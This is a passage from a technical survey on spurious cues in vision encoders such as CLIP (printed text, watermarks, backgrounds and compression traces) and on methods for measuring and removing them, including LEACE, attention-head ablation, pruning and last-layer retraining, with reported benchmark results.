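Training on more images from the same source can strengthen both a cue and the core features. Lin and colleagues, who audited printed text in LAION-2B, also compared models trained on unfiltered DataComp images. When the training set grew from 128 million to 1.28 billion image-text pairs, the average similarity between a printed word and the same word as text rose from 0.268 to 0.338, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 17.6% to 45.9%.

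Lin and colleagues then trained their own model on 107 million LAION pairs after discarding every image in which they detected text. The model had a word similarity of only 0.163 and an ImageNet accuracy of 52.6%. Their filter also removed duplicates and kept only pairs with high CLIP and aesthetic scores, which probably explains part of its accuracy. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, was still more accurate, at 63.3%.

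The earlier finding that OpenCLIP responds more to printed words than OpenAI's CLIP is harder to interpret, because OpenCLIP's training data was both five times larger and filtered with CLIP. Raw similarities can also have different ranges in different models, so it would be better to compare the models' accuracy on pictures with a misleading word.

The same difficulty affects the finding that encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to compression than those trained on ImageNet-1k. Stojnić and colleagues avoided it by building three LAION sets of equal size, and the strength of the correlation still made a difference.

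*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP relied more on backgrounds in the Waterbirds photographs than CLIPpy did, a variant trained on less data (12 million image-text pairs). CLIPpy also has a different design, so this doesn't show that training on less data reduces reliance on backgrounds.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why more data alone may not help. They analyse a simplified CLIP with one core feature and one spurious feature, such as the background. If the background is strong enough and almost always matches the caption, the model makes many errors on images where the two features conflict. For example, if the core feature has mean strength 1 and standard deviation 1, and the background has mean strength 2 and standard deviation 0.5, their formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − Φ(−0.4), or about 66%, where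 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound holds when the number of training pairs is very large, so collecting more pairs with the same correlation does not remove the errors. The proof covers only linear encoders and a simplified loss.

### When a second source breaks the correlation

In the archive of trucks and vans, the watermark matches the class in 950 of 1,000 pictures. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 pictures from a second source, with different vehicles, roads and weather. The effect on the watermark depends on how the second source uses it:

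| Second source | Pictures in the combined set that the watermark classifies correctly | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| 500 trucks and 500 vans, watermarked in the same pattern as before | 95% | 0.90 |
| 500 trucks and 500 vans, half of each watermarked | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 trucks, all watermarked | 97.5% | 0.93 |

All three additions make the archive more varied, but only one weakens the correlation. With that addition, a classifier that relies on the vehicle's shape and is right 92% of the time now scores higher than one that relies on the watermark.

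In the last case, every picture in the second source is a watermarked truck, so that source has no correlation of its own. Combining the sources still strengthens the correlation between watermarks and trucks. The pooled COVID-19 X-rays had a similar problem.

A developer needs to know how the cue and the content are paired across the combined data, which counting the sources doesn't reveal. Breaking this pairing helps less with encoders trained only to match views of the same image, because they can learn a cue that has no link to the content.

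### Current encoders and multimodal chatbots

*RADIO1D* (2026) reports that several multimodal models, including Qwen3-VL, use SigLIP 2 as their vision encoder. It describes DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, as weaker at reading text. DINOv3 may therefore be a better candidate when printed words are the problem, but lettering could still affect its embeddings.

Chatbots built on these encoders can inherit their reliance on spurious cues. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) changed only the vision encoders of several multimodal models, and the models then more accurately answered questions about pictures that contained misleading text.

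Hosseini and colleagues, who developed the SpurLens test, also looked for the source of the bias. They averaged each picture's patch embeddings from a vision encoder and trained a linear classifier on the averages for each object. The classifiers were about 6 points more accurate on pictures with the strongest cues than on those with the weakest, similar to the gap for the whole Qwen2-VL chatbot. The gap also depended on the pictures used to train the classifiers, so the encoder may not be responsible for all of it.

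A better encoder would not fix every error, because some occur without any visual cue. Qwen2-VL falsely identified the target object as present in 6.6% of tests with a completely black picture.

Newer chatbots were not consistently better on SpurLens. These are the gaps in recognition accuracy, in points, between pictures with and without the strongest cue:

| Model | HardImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes | Everyday photographs (COCO) |
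|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. SpurLens may test two models on different cues.

Changing encoders may also leave the same classes weak. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images sorted by how strongly they showed each class's spurious cues. For each class, the study measured the gap in accuracy between images with strong and weak cues. These gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so about half of the variation was shared.

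### Comparing candidates on the same planted cue

A fair comparison uses the same cue, pictures and downstream method for every candidate:

1. Choose the cue from the intended use, not from one candidate's mistakes.
2. Prepare labelled test pictures in three versions: unaltered, with the cue pointing to a wrong class, and with a control patch that is equally visible. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), for example, put a sticker with the wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet pictures.
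3. Train the same kind of classifier on each encoder, with the same labelled examples and the same amount of tuning.
4. Compare accuracy on the unaltered and altered pictures, not just the drop between them.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) shows why the drop can mislead. Researchers added noise to the background of loggerhead turtle pictures and tested four models:

| Model | Original pictures | Noisy background | Drop |
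|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 23.1% | 73.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 53.8% | 35.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6% | 30.8% | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.9% | 46.2% | 30.8 |

ViT-B/32 had the smallest drop, but EfficientNet-B7 was more accurate on both versions and so is the better choice.

When one model is better on the original pictures and another on the altered ones, the choice depends on how common altered pictures will be in use. If a is the first model's lead on the original pictures and b is the second's lead on the altered ones, their average accuracy is equal when the share of altered pictures is a/(a + b). ResNet-50 leads EfficientNet-B7 by 7.7 points on the original pictures and trails it by 30.8 on the noisy ones, so EfficientNet-B7 is better on average when more than 20% of the pictures are noisy.

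The estimate is rough because the percentages match counts out of only 65 pictures. If ResNet-50 had got two fewer of the original pictures right, the break-even share would have been 13%. When the altered pictures all come from one group, such as the patients of one hospital, the auditor should choose the encoder with the higher worst-group accuracy rather than the higher average accuracy.

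## Removing a spurious cue from the embeddings

An auditor who cannot find a better encoder can edit the one in use. Some edits change only the embedding, so they work even when a supplier provides just the vectors. Others switch off parts of the network, which requires access to its layers. SPECTRA goes further, fine-tuning pathology encoders by training new weights.

### Subtracting the cue's direction

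The simplest edit is a projection. The auditor collects pictures with and without the cue, takes the difference between their average embeddings, and scales it to length 1. With u as this direction, each embedding x becomes

x′ = x − (x · u)u

This requires labels for the cue but none for the task.

In the X-ray dictionary described earlier, lettering has the direction (1, 0) and a lung shadow has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A film with lettering of strength 2 and a lung shadow of strength 1 has the embedding (2.6, 0.8). Projecting out the lettering direction turns this into (0, 0.8). The same film without lettering also becomes (0, 0.8), so lettering no longer affects the embedding. But the projection also reduces the lung shadow's squared length from 1 to 0.64. In general, a core direction whose cosine with the cue is c loses a fraction c² of its squared length, which is 36% for the cosine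 of 0.6 here.

*LEACE* (2023) derives an edit that does less damage, least-squares concept erasure. The paper first proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting a cue exactly when the average embedding is the same with and without it. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding, W whitens the embeddings, P keeps only the part that varies with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a cue that is either present or absent, the formula subtracts a multiple of the difference between the average embeddings with and without the cue, and that multiple depends on the whole embedding.

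If lettering and lung shadow vary independently around zero with equal variance, LEACE turns an embedding (x₁, x₂) into (0.75x₂, x₂). The film at (2.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which is the lung shadow's full contribution. Lettering does not affect x₂, so x₂ determines how much of x₁ comes from the lung shadow.

Both edits make the lung shadow indistinguishable from the dictionary's third feature, a pacemaker at (−0.6, 0.8), because the two differ only in the number that encodes lettering. Features can differ in more ways in embeddings with hundreds of numbers, but those that differ mainly along the cue's direction will still become harder to separate.

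The LEACE paper reports a test on short biographies embedded by BERT, a text encoder. After gender was erased from the embeddings, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This matters for a shared encoder because people will fit new classifiers to the edited embeddings.

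### When the cue goes with the diagnosis

Erasure works less well when a cue is correlated with the task, as gender is with profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Among 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of those with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

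Suppose a linear score ignores the tube and averages 1 for films with a pneumothorax and 0 for films without one. It then averages 0.88 over the films with a tube and 0.11 over the rest. LEACE makes these two averages equal for every linear score. Any score that still detects the disease equally well in both groups must therefore be 0.77 lower for a film with a tube than for a film with the same diagnosis and no tube, so the tube now counts as evidence against the disease.

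He and colleagues give a formula for the drop in AUROC under simplifying assumptions. A score with an AUROC of 0.90 among films with the same tube status will reach only about 0.62 when comparing pneumothorax films with a tube against healthy films without one. These comparisons make up 39% of all pairs of a diseased and a healthy film in this collection.

They prove that when the cue and the task are correlated, no edit can hide the cue from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal for the task. In their experiments, tube status was still detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE.

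An alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the average embeddings of films with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. With it, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost under LEACE, and the tube was not much easier to detect within a diagnosis than after LEACE. This approach is better for a spurious cue, because the tube should not affect a film's score once the diagnosis is fixed. But TC-LEACE needs diagnosis labels as well as cue labels, and the edited embeddings are suited only to that one task.

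### What nonlinear models can recover

LEACE equalises only the average embeddings of films with and without lettering. Suppose one number in an embedding is 0 on films without lettering, and on films with lettering is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE does not change the number, and a linear classifier cannot use it to detect the lettering. A small neural network that learns to square the number can detect the lettering every time. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of linear methods. Linear erasure therefore offers little assurance that a multilayer classifier trained on the embeddings will not use the lettering.

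*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even a linear model's predictions can reveal a concept that had been erased from the embeddings when the model sorts inputs into more than two classes.

Stronger erasure methods offer only limited protection. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, blocked particular nonlinear classifiers but found that other kinds could still recover the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the edit keeps fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured this trade-off step by step and found that erasure did less damage to the embeddings of more capable models, which separate concepts better.

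### A linear layer trained against a classifier

Averages are hard to use for a cue with many values, such as compression settings. Stojnić and colleagues instead add a trainable linear layer after the frozen encoder:

1. Recompress ImageNet pictures with known settings, which gives every picture a label without any annotation.
2. Keep the layer fixed and train a linear classifier to predict the settings from its output.
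3. Keep the classifier fixed and adjust the layer. One part of the loss keeps each new embedding close to the original, another pushes apart the embeddings of pictures with the same settings, and a third makes the classifier as uncertain as possible. With 22 settings, the ideal prediction is about 4.5% for each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The layer made encoders less sensitive to compression, whether they were trained with captions, labels or neither. They recognized ImageNet classes as well as before or slightly better.

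It also reduced sensitivity to traces it was not trained on, such as those left by other processing steps and by cameras. This is likely because all these traces lie in a picture's fine detail, so an encoder may represent them in overlapping directions. Visible cues may behave differently. Stojnić and colleagues point to an earlier study in which reducing one visible bias amplified others.

The layer often helped on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted versions of ImageNet pictures, with the largest gains for the most sensitive encoders. It sometimes hurt less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, so an auditor should measure sensitivity first. Compression traces help detect AI-generated images, so anyone using the embeddings for that should test that task separately.

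### Subtracting a dictionary latent

With a sparse dictionary, the auditor can subtract one latent's contribution:

x′ = x − aᵢvᵢ

As before, aᵢ and vᵢ are the latent's activation and direction. The edit changes an embedding only when the latent is active, whereas projection also changes the embeddings of films without lettering. The edit also keeps whatever part of the embedding the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Someone still has to decide which latent represents the cue.

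The edit's quality depends on which latents the dictionary uses. If the dictionary reconstructs the film at (2.6, 0.8) from lettering and a lung shadow, subtracting the lettering leaves the lung shadow intact. If it uses lettering and a pacemaker instead, subtracting the lettering leaves (−0.6, 0.8), so the edited embedding represents a pacemaker rather than a lung shadow.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that an earlier attempt to steer CLIP through such latents protected it against misleading text in images about as well as Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token for the text prompts. Editing the part of the network that reads text in images has worked better.

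### Finding the attention heads that read text

A vision transformer keeps a vector for each image patch and an extra one, the class token, which gathers the information for the embedding. In each layer, several attention heads copy information between these vectors. To update the class token, each head gives the patches and the class token itself weights that sum to 1, then adds the weighted mixture to the class token.

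Each attention head adds its output to the embedding, so its contribution can be studied separately. In 2024, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt searched for the text descriptions that best account for the variation in the output of each CLIP head. An auditor could look for a head whose descriptions concern letters and switch it off.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, searched for such heads by their attention. They first pasted misleading words onto pictures and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then proceeded as follows:

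1. Paste text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs.
2. For each head, measure how much of the attention that the class token pays to patches falls on the text. If the patches get 0.5 in total and the text patches 0.3, the share is 60%.
3. Starting with the highest share, switch off one head at a time, and keep it off if accuracy on pictures with misleading words improves.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by one point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped.

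Switching off a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The procedure selected 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit on 100 ImageNet classes and on a test in which CLIP picks the word in a picture from a short list. The third column shows the result of blurring the text in each picture instead of editing the encoder.

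| CLIP model | Misleading words | Misleading words, blurred | Ordinary pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

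Blurring worked better for all five models and hardly affected ordinary pictures. But it requires running a text detector on every picture, whereas the encoder needs editing only once.

The edit also worked on WhyLesion-CLIP, the skin-lesion model that associated redness with harmless lesions. Pasting misleading labels onto pictures from one melanoma dataset cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit raised it back to 81.4%. A related model for X-rays encoded text more strongly, possibly because of the "R" markers on its training films, Hufe and colleagues think.

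### Why redirect a head's attention

Deleting a head's output can give later layers an input unlike any in training. An alternative is to shift the head's attention from the patches to the class token. If the class token gets weight α, the patches share the remaining 1 − α in their original proportions, and at α = 1 the head passes on nothing from the patches. Hufe and colleagues found that raising α steadily weakened the effect of misleading words in the image, and lowering α strengthened it.

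Redirection probably does little harm because it resembles what these heads already do when an image contains no text. The head in ViT-B with the highest text share attended more strongly to patches when an image contained pasted words. On ordinary ImageNet images, its attention to patches fell into two groups, and the images in the higher group contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. An auditor could therefore also use such a head to find images with text in a collection.

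### Finding the heads without class labels

Dyslexify needs pictures with class labels to decide which heads to switch off. Liu and colleagues' method, which needs no labels, trains a sparse dictionary for each attention block in the last fifth of the network, with separate latents for each head. It then measures each latent's clarity, which is the similarity among the pictures that activate it most. A latent for mallards has high clarity, but one for printed text has low clarity because it responds to book covers, signs and watermarks that otherwise look nothing alike. The method selects heads whose average clarity is more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer, and redirects all their attention to the class token.

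These are average accuracies over five CLIP models:

| Edit | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Low-clarity heads | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Low-clarity heads, only when active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The largest gain for one model on one test set was 46.9 points. Average gains ranged from 15 to 37 points, with the highest on Disentangling, a test set of only 171 pictures. On ordinary pictures, the models lost 1 point on average, and the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost about 3.

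The version in the last row reduces this loss by redirecting a head only when the head's contribution to the class token is unusually large compared with its contributions on text-free pictures. The loss for ViT-bigG/14 fell to 0.4 points, but Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled pictures with misleading words.

Clarity can fail when the pictures used for scoring repeat a few words. When Liu and colleagues pasted words from a set of five onto these pictures, clarity no longer predicted which heads mattered in ViT-H/14, and did so only weakly in ViT-B/16. CLIP treats pictures with the same word as similar, so the text latents looked clear when CLIP was used to measure similarity. Using DINOv2, which learned without captions, solved the problem. A hospital's X-rays often repeat a few markers, so an auditor should measure similarity with an encoder like DINOv2.

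### Pruning early feature maps

Kauffmann and colleagues made the change furthest from the output, in an early layer of CLIP's ResNet-50. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, grids that each record where a particular pattern occurs in the picture. The researchers removed the maps that responded most to text, then measured the accuracy of truck classifiers built on the modified network.

| Feature maps removed | Original truck pictures | With the logo added |
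|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps eliminated nearly all of the logo's effect without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Removing 20 caused about 15 more errors on the 400 pictures, with or without the logo, so the additional maps must have carried information about the trucks. Early maps tend to respond to simple strokes and edges, which appear in vehicles as well as letters.

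The safe range of 5 to 10 pruned maps comes from tests on eight truck classes and one logo. Other classes may need the pruned maps, so an auditor should choose how many to prune using pictures from the intended tasks, then check that number on separate pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repaired version of PubMedCLIP, so it is unknown whether pruning would reduce its false positives on the COVID-19 X-rays.

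### Testing an edit

The auditor should first check whether the cue still works by repeating the planted-cue test with a newly trained downstream classifier, because refitting can bring a bias back, as it did in the biography results. If users may train nonlinear models, the test should include one. The test should also vary the cue. Liu and colleagues found that scrambled letters identified almost the same heads as real words in ViT-B/16, which suggests that these heads respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. An edit that removes a hospital's printed marker may therefore also suppress handwriting or a ruler's markings, but this has to be tested.

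The second test is whether the core features remain intact after the cue is removed. Average accuracy on easy classes is a weak check of this. Dyslexify lowered ViT-L's accuracy by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-100 but by 1.7 points on a test of telling aircraft models apart. Worst-group accuracy and accuracy on similar-looking classes are more likely to reveal the damage.

The auditor also needs to test the model on tasks where the cue is useful. Dyslexify lowers reading performance by up to 30 points, as intended, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using the edited models where text matters. A buyer who sees only the ImageNet score would not know about this loss.

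A random edit of the same size serves as a control. In the LEACE paper, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information. For attention heads, the control is to redirect an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

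These tests should use the vectors that the downstream model receives. Dyslexify protects only the class token, but many multimodal chatbots also use the patch vectors, so text in an image can still reach the language model through them.

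## Choosing between repairing the encoder and correcting each downstream model

Editing an encoder changes the embeddings used by every model built on it. Developers can instead leave the encoder alone and correct each model separately. Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder, whereas research on supervised classifiers suggests that correcting only the last layer is often enough.

### The case for repairing the encoder

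Kauffmann and colleagues argue that downstream correction may not be sustainable because developers have to repeat it for every new task. A hospital that corrects its pneumonia classifier would have to separately correct a tuberculosis classifier built on the same encoder. Repairing the encoder would protect both, and the hospital could keep training classifiers in its usual way.

Their experiments test this claim on only one downstream task, classifying the eight truck classes with the pruned CLIP encoder. Better evidence that one repair can help with many tasks comes from pathology, where fine-tuning with SPECTRA raised the average score on 38 slide-classification tasks for all seven encoders.

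Another reason to repair the encoder is that no probe can recover a core feature the encoder has suppressed, such as the small digit that SimCLR hardly learned next to a large one. This is a good reason to fine-tune or replace the encoder, but not to prune or project, because those edits only remove information. Removing the angler's face from an embedding does not add information about the fish, and Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for their fish classifiers.

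### The case for correcting each model

A cue that misleads one model may be useful to another. Lettering is useful for reading signs, for example, and compression traces for detecting AI-generated images. The same conflict can arise within one classifier. Delzer and Bender note that a concept can be spurious for one class and valid for another, and a projection applied to all classes cannot account for that difference. Water, for instance, is only background in a picture of a duck but is part of what defines a seashore.

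Many users also receive only vectors from a supplier, which rules out any edit inside the network.

Changing the embeddings also changes the outputs of models that already work. Suppose a classifier scores an X-ray as 0.2 times the first embedding number plus 0.5 times the second, and flags disease when the score is above 0.5. In the earlier two-number example, a film with lettering and a lung shadow has the embedding (2.6, 0.8) and scores 0.92. Projecting out the lettering gives (0, 0.8) and a score of 0.40. A film with the same shadow and no lettering falls from 0.52 to 0.40, so the classifier now misses the disease in both films. Every existing model therefore needs to be refitted and revalidated after a repair.

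### Retraining the last layer

The best-known downstream correction comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They call it deep feature reweighting, and it works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data in the usual way. A developer who uses a pretrained encoder can skip this step.
2. Set aside a small labelled collection in which every group is the same size. The researchers kept all of the smallest group in the validation data and sampled the same number from each of the others.
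3. Discard the last layer and fit a new linear classifier to the embeddings of this collection, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
4. Repeat with other random samples, ten in all, and average the weights.

In the balanced collection the cue no longer predicts the label, so the new classifier gains little by relying on it. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction.

| Dataset | Spurious cue | Worst group | Overall |
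|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups of people mentioned | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Overall accuracy fell because it weights groups by their proportions in the training data, where the cue usually helps. Worst-group results were within about three points of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training data, whereas last-layer retraining used them only for the validation data.

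Refitting the last layer works because the networks learned the core features but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), a follow-up study, compared networks after refitting their last layers and found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised robust training.

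Retraining only the last layer does not always correct a model. In one test, each image had an easy digit on top and a harder picture below, and the digit always matched the label. A new linear classifier could recover the information in the lower picture when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. In another test, an ImageNet network based 21.4% of its decisions on shape instead of texture. Retraining its last layer on altered pictures raised that share to only 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same pictures gave 81.4%.

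These networks were also trained with labels for the task, or at least for ordinary objects, which encouraged them to learn the core features. Training without labels may not do this. A developer can check whether an encoder learned them by fitting a probe to balanced data. If the probe does well on every group, the encoder has the features the task needs. If it still does badly on one group despite plenty of examples, the feature may be missing or may require a nonlinear classifier. The check takes little computing, since Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer on 1.2 million stored embeddings in minutes on one GPU.

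### Correcting a model without group labels

Balancing the data requires someone to know the cue and label it. However, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that last-layer retraining can work surprisingly well without group labels, and that class balancing alone explains a significant gain in some cases.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, use a model's mistakes to find the cue. Suppose a classifier labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird". Whatever the picture shares with real waterbird pictures, in the classifier's view, is probably not the bird. The method has three steps:

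1. Take held-out pictures with class labels. Within each class, separate those with high loss from those with low loss, and keep the ones on which the model is most confident.
2. Learn a few directions in the embeddings that are enough, by themselves, to make the frozen classifier give the same answer for correctly and wrongly classified pictures.
3. Retrain the last layer so that it classifies the full embeddings well and does badly when it receives only the part along those directions.

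Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with groups defined by race and gender, and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. Last-layer retraining reached 72.7% on CheXpert and 72.2% on CelebA, but Zheng and colleagues gave it class labels instead of group labels. In the original study, it reached 88.3% on CelebA with group labels and more of the validation data. On Waterbirds, the two methods were nearly tied, at 90.8% and 90.3%.

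ShortcutProbe needs examples that the model misclassifies. When it used training images, which the model already classified correctly, it hardly improved on the uncorrected Waterbirds model. It also helped somewhat when the directions were random, so part of its benefit may not come from identifying the cue.

If the available data contains no examples that the classifier gets wrong, a developer can generate them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator changes a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the class actually changed. If erasing the watermark changed the classifier's answer from "truck" to "van", the teacher still labels the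 picture a truck. The developer adds it to the training set as a truck without a watermark, which the archive lacked, then retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

The method needs no labels for the cue and can work even when the cue accompanies its class in every picture. It takes more computation than the other methods here, and someone has to judge the pictures. It is hard to extend to many classes because the generator has to produce a separate set of pictures for each change of class.

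### Five corrections on the same networks

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four methods that use group labels. They trained small networks from scratch on 1,000 pictures per dataset, usually with only eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each minority group. Two of the methods estimate the cue's direction inside the network. P-ClArC projects it out and then fine-tunes the later layers, while RR-ClArC fine-tunes with a penalty on sensitivity to it. The scores are accuracies averaged over the four groups, with correct group labels:

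| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn squares, cue in both classes | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Lymph nodes, cue in both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Lymph nodes, cue weaker in one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
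| Average gain, all nine datasets | | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 19.4 |

On most datasets, last-layer retraining had only 32 balanced pictures, all of which the network had already trained on. On the follicles, where it had 372 pictures, it came second. CFKD also changed only the last layer in this study, yet it raised the score on the squares from 51.1 to 94.5. The frozen layers must therefore have contained the core feature, and last-layer retraining failed there for lack of examples.

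CFKD had an advantage too, because its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data. The network took the place of an expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 generated pictures per dataset. Bender also developed CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

Group labels were the main practical obstacle. When the researchers inferred them by clustering heatmaps, the labels were good enough to use on only five of the nine datasets. On the follicles, RR-ClArC then scored 68.8, below the uncorrected network. The methods differ in what they require:

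| Method | Labels for the cue | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Enough examples of the rarest group |
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | Ability to train the whole network |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | A representative sample, with and without the cue in one class | Access to the network's layers |
| ShortcutProbe | None | Held-out pictures on which the model struggles |
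| CFKD | None | An image generator and a reliable judge |

This study nearly compares the two places of repair, since some methods changed only the last layer and others changed earlier ones. But each network served a single task, so the study cannot show whether one repair would have helped several models. Kauffmann and colleagues did not compare the pruned CLIP with a truck classifier corrected downstream. A direct test would prune CLIP for one set of classifiers, retrain the last layers of another set on pictures with the logo spread evenly over the classes, and compare both sets on the same tasks, including one that requires reading.

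### When correcting one cue strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when a dataset has two cues. (They are not the team behind HERO.) They pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds and added an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both the background and the object matched the type of car 95% of the time. They then corrected networks using labels for the background alone and measured how far accuracy fell when one cue was misleading:

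| Training | Drop with misleading background | Drop with misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Last layer retrained, backgrounds balanced | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Whole network trained on balanced backgrounds | −1.3 | 36.4 |

Balancing the backgrounds left the object as an easy cue that was still right 95% of the time. When only the object was labelled, the background remained as the easy cue, and last-layer retraining increased the accuracy drop caused by misleading backgrounds from 15.4 to 19.1 points. Training the whole network reduced reliance on the labelled cue more than last-layer retraining did, but it also increased reliance on the other cue far more.

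The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but it increased the accuracy gain from a watermark on the "carton" class from 30 to 36 percentage points, a difference of three pictures out of the 50 in that class's validation set.

By contrast, the linear layer that Stojnić and colleagues trained to hide compression settings also made encoders less sensitive to other traces. The two findings may be compatible, because processing traces probably overlap in the embeddings, whereas a background and a cow are separate things. The layer was also trained without class labels, so training did not reward reliance on another cue. A probe fitted afterwards does use class labels and could still start relying on one, so an auditor should test for other known cues after refitting.

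Li and colleagues propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble for correcting several cues at once. It keeps one shared encoder and trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as changed textures or added watermarks. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On the car pictures, the accuracy drops shrank to 2.1 points for backgrounds and 2.7 for objects. With a self-supervised encoder, MAE, the method reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (83.72% before, 83.68% after). The developer needs no labels for the cues but has to know what they are and how to alter them.

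### How many models justify a shared repair?

Let S be the cost of repairing the encoder, R the cost of revalidating one model afterwards, and D the cost of correcting one model separately. For n models, the shared repair costs S + nR and separate correction costs nD. If D is greater than R, sharing is cheaper when

n > S / (D − R)

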